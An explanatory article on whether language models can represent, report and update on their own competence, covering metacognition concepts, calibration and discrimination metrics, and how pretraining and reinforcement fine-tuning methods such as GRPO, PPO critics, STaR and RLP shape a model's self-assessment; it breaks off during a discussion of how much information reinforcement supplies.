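# Whether language models can represent and update on their own performance and competence

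## What would it mean for a language model to know its own performance?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer questions, but some of its answers are wrong. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science study whether some quantity inside the model differs between the questions it will get right and those it will get wrong, whether the confidence it states matches its actual success rate, and whether its results change either the internal quantity or the stated confidence. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people judge and control their own thinking.

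A model's knowledge of its own performance matters in practice because someone who asks it for a diagnosis or a piece of code wants to know which answers to check. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a model working as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools, needs some basis for deciding when to verify a step and when the task is finished.

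### How a model works and what stays fixed

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits the name "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. The weights are the numbers that determine how these transformations work, and a large model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for one text. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could follow. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context is the text available to the model at each step, including the model's own earlier output.

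Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of existing text, often trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After each prediction, the program supplies the actual token and discards the model's guess, so the model never continues from its own output or receives feedback on how its own attempt ended. Supervised fine-tuning then applies much the same procedure to a smaller set of good answers to instructions.

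In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own complete attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Training often uses an attempt's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline such as the average score of other attempts at the same task.

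Once training stops and people start using the model, its weights no longer change. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a deployed model as a function without memory that takes in a prompt and returns an answer. Chatbots seem to remember only because software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. A model will still often handle a problem better when a few solved examples come before it in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. If a model fails at a puzzle on Monday and someone gives it the same puzzle in a fresh conversation on Tuesday, it is exactly as likely to fail as before.

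### Where a record of success could sit

That leaves a handful of places in which a success or failure could leave a trace.

| Place | How long it lasts | What a result could leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the next round of training | Changed odds of similar attempts; possibly a general estimate of ability |
| Activations | While the model processes the current text | A pattern that differs between likely successes and likely failures |
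| Context | Until the conversation ends or software trims it | A readable result, such as a failed test or a user's correction |
| Outside memory | As long as someone keeps the file | A log of tasks and outcomes |
| Training program | As long as the run or its logs | The exact score of every attempt |

A model's weights and context determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences. If nothing in the context indicates that yesterday's answer was wrong, and the model has not been trained since, its activations cannot encode that fact. They can still encode a prediction that the model will do badly on this sort of question. Such a prediction is easy to confuse with a record of past failure, because a probe or a question about the model's confidence might pick up either.

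Outside memory depends on the harness, the ordinary code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and stores information. Reflexion, an agent design that van Duijn and colleagues describe, saves lessons from failed attempts in this memory and adds them to the prompt for the next try. The system as a whole learns from its failures, although the model itself does not change. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

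The training program holds the most complete record of the model's performance, but the model normally has no access to it. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the program scores each attempt after it ends, and the score is used to adjust the weights so that similar attempts become more or less likely. These adjustments might also lead the model to form an estimate of how often it succeeds, but nothing in the procedure requires this.

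### Representing, reporting and updating

Someone who remarks that a model "knows how good it is" at geometry could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

A model *represents* its competence if its weights or activations carry information about how well it will do. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small predictor trained to extract the information from the activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the information may have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. A model *reports* its competence correctly if its stated confidence, the probability of success it gives in words or numbers, matches how often it succeeds. A model *updates* on its results if successes and failures change what it later does or says.

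Each of these can hold without the others. A model might represent its own performance without reporting it accurately or updating on its results. For example, a probe might identify most of the model's upcoming errors from its activations, while the model answers "95%" whenever it is asked how sure it is, even after twenty failures in a row.

A model can also report its performance correctly by relying on outside information. If a developer's hidden instructions accurately state that the model solves 60% of a certain class of problems, the model can repeat the figure. Less artificially, a model that has learned from human writing which questions people find hard will be less confident on those questions. This is useful, but it is knowledge about the questions rather than about the model itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) argues that current models are largely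 in this position, because a model's difficulty estimates predict another model's performance about as well as they predict its own. Such a model would lack privileged access, which is knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same information would not have.

Updating alone is perhaps the most familiar case, since reinforcement fine-tuning does it by design. Results change the weights and the model solves more puzzles than before, but when asked how well it does at puzzles, it may give the same figure as before training. "Learning from results" can therefore refer to an update of skill or of the self-estimate. A chess player who loses fifty games may play better afterwards, which is an update of skill, or may form a more modest view of their own strength, which is an update of the self-estimate, and either can happen without the other. Evidence that models improve through practice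 does not show that they also update their self-estimates.

### Competence at what?

Suppose a model solves 60% of competition geometry problems, but would solve one of the harder ones in only about 30% of attempts. Attempts differ because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. On one attempt, the model substitutes its answer back into the problem's conditions and finds that everything fits. A well-informed confidence would be 60% for problems of this kind, 30% for this problem before trying it, and perhaps 99% for the checked answer. These figures are compatible because the first is an average over problems, the second is an average over the attempts the model could make at this problem, and the third applies to a single answer.

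*The future of metacognition research* draws a similar distinction in psychology, between "local" judgements of single answers and "global" ones. In its example, a student's confidence in one exam answer feeds into an estimate for the whole exam, which feeds into a view of their academic ability. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, compared how people form global estimates with and without feedback. Without feedback, people underestimated themselves, although they performed just as well. To build a global estimate in the same way, a deployed model would have to accumulate it in its context or in outside memory, because its weights do not change.

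*Metacognition About Memory* calls a judgement about future performance prospective and one about past performance retrospective. A feeling of knowing, in the sense relevant here, is a prospective judgement of whether one can answer correctly. A retrospective judgement can also draw on the answer itself, and for many tasks checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, multiplying factors together is much easier than factoring a large number. A model could therefore be good at catching its errors and poor at predicting them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses factual multiple-choice questions for this reason, so that confidence reflects whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can verify one it has already given.

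The same work distinguishes confidence that follows accuracy from confidence that follows output consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Accuracy and consistency often go together, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if, for example, it names the same wrong city every time.

### Monitoring and control

Much of this research uses a framework from Nelson and Narens (1990), which divides cognition into an object level that does the task and a meta-level that oversees it. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it and controls it by sending instructions back. For example, a student revising vocabulary judges which words have not stuck (monitoring) and spends more time on those (control). *When to look at maps in navigation* describes this pattern as well supported in studies of learners.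 The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry adds a stronger condition, that the meta-level contains a model of the object level, a kind of simulation of it. It is far from obvious that a language model contains such a simulation, or that its single stack of layers divides into two levels at all.

A language model can monitor its own performance without using that information to control its behaviour. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is built around this distinction. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and the main measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that withdraws mainly wrong answers is both monitoring its performance and acting on what it detects. A model that keeps every answer scores zero, which Cacioli reads as consistent with monitoring without control.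 That score is equally consistent with no monitoring, and distinguishing the two requires examining the model's activations as well as its behaviour. To test judgements made before answering, the battery instead lets the model answer directly, take a hint for reduced credit, or decline.

Control in this sense can end with the task. A model might notice a likely error, correct it, and be no different in the next conversation. A model could therefore have a full monitoring and control loop without updating on its results.

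Writers on language models use "metacognition" much more loosely than this. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition. Some researchers mean a model's ability to evaluate its competence from internal representations. Others mean a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. In many papers, the word means only that a model rereads and revises its output. Prompting a model to "reflect" can improve an answer, but the improvement doesn't show that the model could tell the first answer was bad. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest asking of each finding what the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the result of that monitoring controls anything. These are sensible questions, and a fair amount of work described as metacognition lacks good answers to them.

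### Measures of self-assessment

To measure a model's self-assessment, researchers need a set of tasks, a record of which ones the model solved, and the model's confidence on each task. This confidence may be a number the model states or one that researchers compute from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The two measure different things and can disagree for the same answer.

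Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of success. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots, for each confidence threshold, the share of successes above the threshold against the share of failures above it. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

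A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks could state 60% confidence on every task. It could also state 90% on each task it solves and 80% on each task it fails. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives this second pattern as a hypothetical example for a person taking a general knowledge test.

| Measure | 60% every time | 90% on successes, 80% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 86% |
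| Overconfidence | 0 | 26 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 38 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the success rate, when the difference is positive. For the model in the right-hand column, it is 86 minus 60, or 26 points. This understates the model's errors because those in opposite directions partly cancel: its confidence is 10 points too low on its 60 successes and 80 points too high on its 40 failures. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the size of the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The two gaps therefore add instead of canceling, and the result is 38 points.

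The constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The 90/80 pattern is badly calibrated, but anyone who has noticed it can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones by reading "90" as right and "80" as wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair to argue that expected calibration error rewards the wrong model. However, a user who has not noticed the pattern could be seriously misled by 80% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, treat both calibration and discrimination as vital, because poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score and zero discrimination makes the score useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

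The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the model's confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Fleming and Lau break it down into an outcome term plus a calibration term minus a resolution term. The outcome term is the success rate times the failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration is the squared gap between confidence and success rate, averaged over groups of answers with the same confidence. Resolution is how far the success rates of those groups spread around the overall rate. The constant 60% scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24, and the 90/80 pattern scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. These scores are close, although the two cases are very different, because the 90/80 pattern's perfect resolution nearly offsets its poor calibration. The outcome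 term also makes scores hard to compare between models. A model that solves 95 of 100 tasks and always states 95% gets 0.0475, far better than either score above, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures at all.

AUROC has a related weakness, because a higher score may reflect better task performance and no better self-assessment. A model that guesses at random between two possible answers is right half the time by luck, and it has no information to tell the lucky answers from the wrong ones. A model that is better at the task has more information for judging its answers, which can raise its AUROC.

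The M-ratio corrects for this. Suppose the task is to judge whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence, as in one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks. Signal detection theory summarises performance as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the internal evidence for "deleted" and for "intact". Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which means that the confidence judgement loses 30% of the evidence behind the decision. A value of 1 is ideal, and values above 1 can occur if further evidence arrives between the answer and the rating.

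The correction requires a d′ to divide by, and d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so the correction can't be applied to open questions such as "who wrote this novel?" Cacioli used the M-ratio on such questions in an earlier version of the same paper, but dropped it because its numerator and denominator then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which makes the ratio close to 1 almost regardless of the model. The replacement measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes, which would be 0 for the constant 60% and 1 for the 90/80 pattern. The correction may be incomplete even on two-choice tasks, since Servajean and Servajean note recent challenges to the old view that the M-ratio is wholly independent of task ability and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

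## What does each stage of training reinforce?

A model's confidence comes from its training, whether someone reads it from token probabilities or asks for it in words. Pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning change the weights by nearly the same formula, but they differ in whose text the model learns from and how much each piece of text counts. These two differences largely determine how a success or failure can change the weights.

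### Two rules with one form

A model's last layer gives each possible next token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raising one token's score raises its probability and lowers the probability of every other token. Each training step calculates which changes to the scores would help, then works backward through the layers to find the corresponding changes to the weights.

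Suppose the context is "The museum is in", and the model gives "Paris" 70%, "Lyon" 20% and "Rome" 10%. In the pretraining text, the next token is "Lyon". Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual token. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, derive the resulting push on the scores for supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss:

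push = (actual next token) − (predicted probabilities)

Here "actual next token" stands for a list with 1 for that token and 0 for every other. In the example, the push is (0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is −0.7 for "Paris", +0.8 for "Lyon" and −0.1 for "Rome". If the model had already given "Lyon" 99%, the push for "Lyon" would have been only +0.01. The rule therefore corrects the model most when it gave the actual token a low probability. Li and colleagues object that such a token may be either valuable information or a mistake in the text.

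In reinforcement fine-tuning, the tokens come from the model's own attempts, and each attempt's advantage enters the formula. The standard rule is called a policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give its push on the scores:

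push = advantage × [(sampled token) − (predicted probabilities)]

If the model sampled "Lyon" and the attempt's advantage was +1, the push is the same as in pretraining. If the advantage was −1, every sign flips, so "Lyon" gets −0.8, "Paris" +0.7 and "Rome" +0.1. Chen and colleagues point out that penalising one token has to raise others, some of which may also be wrong. If the museum is in Rome, penalising "Lyon" raises "Paris" more than "Rome".

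The bracketed term is the same in both rules. In pretraining, the token comes from the training text and the weight is always 1, whereas in a policy-gradient step, the model chooses the token and the weight depends on how the attempt turned out.

People who design training methods know well that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as one formula with two variable parts, a data source and a coefficient, which is 1 for supervised fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a fixed dataset and an advantage fixed at 1. *GFT* (2026) recasts it as reinforcement learning in which an attempt gets a point only if it reproduces the expert's text exactly, and each success is weighted by one divided by its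 probability. If a model would write the expert's answer once in a million attempts, that success gets a weight of a million. The weight cancels out the rarity, so the program can train on the expert's text directly instead of sampling attempts.

The equivalence is sound, but the word "reward" can mislead here because the rule measures agreement with the expert's text, not whether the model succeeded. The model would receive full reward for reproducing an error in that text and none for a correct answer in different words.

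*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises supervised fine-tuning for giving the same coefficient to examples the model has mastered and to those it cannot solve. It proposes subtracting the model's current probability of success as a baseline. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the bracket already shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty. But the coefficient itself contains no information about competence, and the training program would supply some by subtracting the baseline.

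### Where each rule comes to rest

Suppose a thousand questions in the pretraining text look alike to a model, and the answer is A for 700 of them and B for 300. If the model gives A a probability of p, the average push on A's score is 0.7 − p. This raises p when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above, so p settles at 0.7. The model ends up with an accurate probability although nobody has graded any of its own answers.

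Reinforcement learning on the same thousand questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the model's probability of answering A, the average push on A's score is p × (1 − p) × (0.7 − 0.3). This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training raises p until the model always answers A. Performance improves, because a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right on 58% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always answers A is right on 70%. However, the model's probabilities no longer show that A is right on only 70% of the questions, and its output consistency is perfect even though it is wrong on the other 30%.

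Actual training runs include constraints, such as a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, so they seldom put all the probability on a single continuation. But Chen and colleagues describe a familiar tendency for long reinforcement runs to concentrate the model's probabilities on fewer and fewer continuations.

The argument about pretraining concerns single tokens, but most answers are longer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration extends to meanings. They measured a model's confidence by the consistency of its outputs. They sampled many answers to each question, had a second language model reduce each answer to a short standard form, and took the share of the most common answer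 as the model's confidence.

Their explanation starts from a model that is not calibrated in this sense. Suppose that when the model's top answer has a share of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its log loss by shifting some probability away from the top answer whenever the share is about 70%. Because this is an easy improvement, pretraining should produce it if the model is able to make the adjustment. To make it, the model needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer before it has chosen the first word. Such an estimate is plausible for short answers. When a model reasons at length before answering, the answer depends on reasoning that does not exist yet, so the explanation no longer predicts calibration.

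Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. They prove only weaker versions of the other steps, and they test the whole chain by experiment. Across four sets of questions and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, models with only pretraining were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any format, roughly as one would expect from the example of A and B where that training included reinforcement.

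If this account is right, pretraining gives a model some information about the answer it is about to give, and on ordinary questions that information tracks the chance that the answer is correct. The model would then have a representation of its competence that came from learning how often texts of this kind continue in a given way, rather than from a record of its successes. So where most texts repeat the same misconception, a model can predict the text very well and still be confidently wrong about the world.

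### Text in which someone corrects a mistake

Pretraining text contains some failures. For example, a student on a forum might get a sum wrong, notice, and try again. Pretraining treats such a passage like any other, so the model learns what people tend to write after a wrong step, but the mistake and its discovery are the student's, not the model's.

Writers usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so text that shows a mistake being corrected is uncommon. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore generated their own with a program that writes school-style word problems. The problems involve quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and the number of classrooms in each school, and a solution computes these quantities in order. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends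 on. To create error-correction data, the program inserted such a premature step before a correct step with a set probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back".

The models trained on problems with at most 15 operations and were tested on problems with up to 23. On the longest problems, a model pretrained on flawless solutions got 78% right, while a model pretrained on solutions where the probability of an inserted mistake was one half got 94–95% right. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second saw fewer problems because the mistakes used some of its tokens.

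Ye and colleagues found that models trained on solutions with many inserted mistakes mostly did not make mistakes themselves. With mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%, models went back to correct one fewer than 0.3 times per solution on average, even on long problems. The correct continuation was still more likely at each step, while the mistakes were spread over many possibilities. Excluding the mistaken tokens from the loss was unnecessary.

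The result suggests that imitating other people's corrections in such text can teach a model to correct its own mistakes, not only how corrections read. To predict where the "go back" marker comes, a model has to work out whether the quantity just named is ready to compute. The same check works on a step that the model wrote itself.

The activations of models pretrained only on flawless solutions already contained some information about mistakes, but using it to correct them improved accuracy only slightly. After such a model had named a quantity too early, a probe on its activations identified the problem about 60% of the time. When Ye and colleagues used this kind of detector to make the model redo suspect steps, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on error-correction data with LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights,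 did not help much either. Fine-tuning all the weights did help, given enough data, but that is close to resuming pretraining.

All this comes from one family of artificial problems with one sharply defined kind of mistake, and natural text is much messier. The corrections also carry no information about how often this particular model makes mistakes, because the rate of mistakes in the data was a setting in the program.

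### One reinforcement step in numbers

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the model's own results. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

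If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program then applies the policy-gradient rule to every token of all eight attempts, using the weight of the attempt the token belongs to.

| Right out of eight | Mean | Weight of a right attempt | Weight of a wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
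|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

An attempt counts most when its outcome, right or wrong, is unusual for the model on that problem. The last column matters because Bay and Yearick (2026) prove, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, that the update from one problem equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that makes the right attempts more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. This multiplier, the standard deviation, is largest when the group is evenly split, and it is the same for two right answers out of eight as for six.

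When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Many versions of GRPO also include the penalty for drifting, which can still change the weights slightly.) Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, using recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. A variant called DAPO discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

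If a model fails a problem on all eight attempts, or solves it on all eight, that is strong evidence about whether it can solve the problem. A person would learn something about their own ability from either result, but GRPO gets no training signal because it relies on differences between good and bad attempts, and these groups contain none.

The mean of 0.25 is still an estimate of the model's competence at this problem, but a rough one, because very different success rates can produce it. A model with a true success rate of 10% would get exactly two out of eight in 15% of groups, and a model with a true rate of 50% would do so in 11%. Bay and Yearick explain that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the attempt leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces the noise. Subtracting the group's own mean has the same effect, up to a constant factor.

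The model's context doesn't include this number or the program's other records. The program uses the number once and then discards it, unless someone keeps the logs. By then, the update has changed the model whose ability the number described.

### Critics, reward models and self-made text

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), comes closer to learning a self-estimate. It trains a second network, called the critic or value function, alongside the language model. At each token, the critic predicts how much reward the attempt will earn from then on. If the critic predicted 0.25 and the attempt earned 1, the advantage is roughly +0.75, though the full calculation combines the critic's predictions across the attempt.

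A critic has many of the features we would expect in a sense of competence. It learns from this particular model's results, its predictions track the model's ability as it changes, and it can lower its forecast halfway through an attempt that is going badly. But it is a separate network, and it is not needed once training ends. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic is typically about as large as the language model itself, and that training an accurate one is hard when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO replaces it with the group's mean reward, largely to avoid training this second network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the critic as learned with another copy of the original language model. If such a copy can learn to forecast success from the text so far, then a network of that kind can extract some forecast from the text, but this does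 not show whether the original network also computes one.

The critic is easy to confuse with the reward model, a second model that imitates human preferences and grades attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers and uses it in place of an automatic check on tasks such as writing a tactful letter. A reward model would give the same letter the same grade whoever wrote it, whereas a critic predicts how well one particular writer will do.

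With a reward model, "success" means a high score from that model, which may not match what people wanted. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the training algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, even though about 20% of the labels are wrong in a dataset of mathematical steps that people annotated carefully. It also found that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the language model has changed, so it kept retraining its own as training went on. Even a complete log of training rewards is therefore only as accurate a record of competence as the grader was.

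STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) is a simpler method that needs neither an advantage nor a critic. A model attempts a set of problems, the program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trains on those by ordinary next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a form of reinforcement learning. In terms of the two rules, the model chose the tokens, and the weight is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts from GRPO and finds that, with a simplified all-or-nothing reward, the GRPO update takes the form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output.

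STaR uses a model's results to choose its training data but leaves those results out of the data. The model trains on a file of correct solutions, with nothing to indicate that it wrote them or how many failed attempts the program discarded. If the program keeps one solution per problem, a problem the model always solves looks the same as one it solved once in a hundred tries. GRPO also trains on the failed attempts, making them less likely. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, it did better than training on correct attempts alone, even when the program kept drawing new attempts from the current model.

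### Credit for lucky reasoning

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If a model reaches the right answer because two arithmetic errors cancel, training reinforces both errors along with the correct steps. If an attempt fails because of its tenth step, training also discourages the nine good steps before it. A remark such as "I am certain of this" gets the same advantage as the calculation beside it, whether or not the certainty was justified.

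Good reasoning succeeds more often, so training can still reinforce it. Tsilivis and colleagues show this with the parity task, in which a model has to multiply a string of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Multiplying them one at a time is easy, but giving the answer at once is so hard to learn that a model does no better than chance. In one experiment, 25% of the pretraining examples showed the running product and 75% gave only the answer. The pretrained model reproduced these proportions when sampled. It was right whenever it wrote out the running product and half the time when it gave only the answer, so 62.5% of its attempts were correct.

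A reward for the final answer alone also reinforces those lucky short guesses. But among the successful attempts, the share of long ones is 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%. If the model trains on its successes until it reproduces that mix, the share will be 57% in the next round and 73% in the one after. In the experiments, models that always chose the most likely token scored at chance before reinforcement and 100% after a short period of it. Their answers grew from a single number to the full 50. But reinforcement that began too early in pretraining sometimes did not produce a model that solved the task, and STaR became unstable when it rewarded only the final answer and sampled very varied attempts.

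The training program counted only right answers, so it favoured the better method only because that method produced more of them over many attempts. Where a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer as often as careful work does, this kind of reward can't favour the careful work. One remedy is to score each step, which requires a model that can judge individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, and this worked better than scoring only the outcome.

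### Rewards during pretraining

Pretraining has generally used text written by others, while reinforcement learning has used the model's own attempts. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 mix the two.

The mildest change is to when reinforcement learning happens. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, this could raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs this early failed to improve. They also averaged the updates from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in every step, so that the model learned from a textbook solution and its own scored attempts at the same time. Researchers disagree about whether such gains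 are new abilities or better use of old ones.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), turns next-token prediction into a scored task. At a chosen position in a text, the model writes out some reasoning and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the original text and 0 otherwise. The program samples eight attempts per position and updates the model with GRPO. It skips positions that a small model predicts easily, since reasoning would add little there.

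On the hardest positions, the RPT model predicted 23.75% of tokens correctly. The model it started from scored 1.41% when it reasoned first and 20.43% with ordinary direct prediction. The second score is the fair baseline, so the gain was about three percentage points. The experiment was also narrower than the name "reinforcement pre-training" suggests, because the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger one and the text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions.

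In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) raise these objections and propose a finer reward. Like RPT, their method has the model write a thought before the next token, but it scores the thought by its effect on the model's prediction rather than by whether a guess is right. The reward is the log probability of the actual next token with the thought in context, minus its log probability without the thought. If a thought raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The probability without the thought comes from a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the model's recent weights. Training compares several thoughts at the same position and computes the weight update from the thought tokens only.

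Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and raised its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical fine-tuning, the RLP model kept part of its lead, scoring 42.5% against 39.9%. Sampling thoughts takes a lot of computation, but they report that RLP stayed ahead even when ordinary pretraining got 35 times as much data to match the computation.

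Both methods are exceptions to the rule that pretraining doesn't score a model's own output. The model writes the tokens that training strengthens or weakens, though the training text still determines what counts as correct. In RLP, the reward measures whether thinking helped the model at that point in the text, which is information about the model itself. The training program uses this reward to weight the tokens of the thought, but never puts the number in the model's context.

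## Does reinforcement add abilities or select among those pretraining gave?

A model that solves 20% of a set of problems before reinforcement fine-tuning may solve 80% afterwards. It may have learned new methods, or it may be using methods from pretraining more reliably, and researchers disagree about which happens more. The answer affects what the model could know about its own competence. If reinforcement mostly changes how often the model uses its existing methods, what it learned in pretraining about when those methods work could still be right, and only its estimate of how often it succeeds would be out of date. If the model learned a new method, it would have little earlier information about when that method works.

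### How much a scored attempt can teach

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. He accepts that reinforcement matters a great deal in practice. His argument starts from how much information imitation and reinforcement each supply.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, a model already predicts most tokens fairly well, so each one supplies only about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it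 supplies an average of 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain in advance. An attempt at a hard problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, so even a full bit works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining therefore offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token, although these figures are upper limits and a model may learn less from either.

Byrnes also counts bits another way, with invented numbers. Suppose an untrained model would succeed at a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributed 322 bits and reinforcement about 10.

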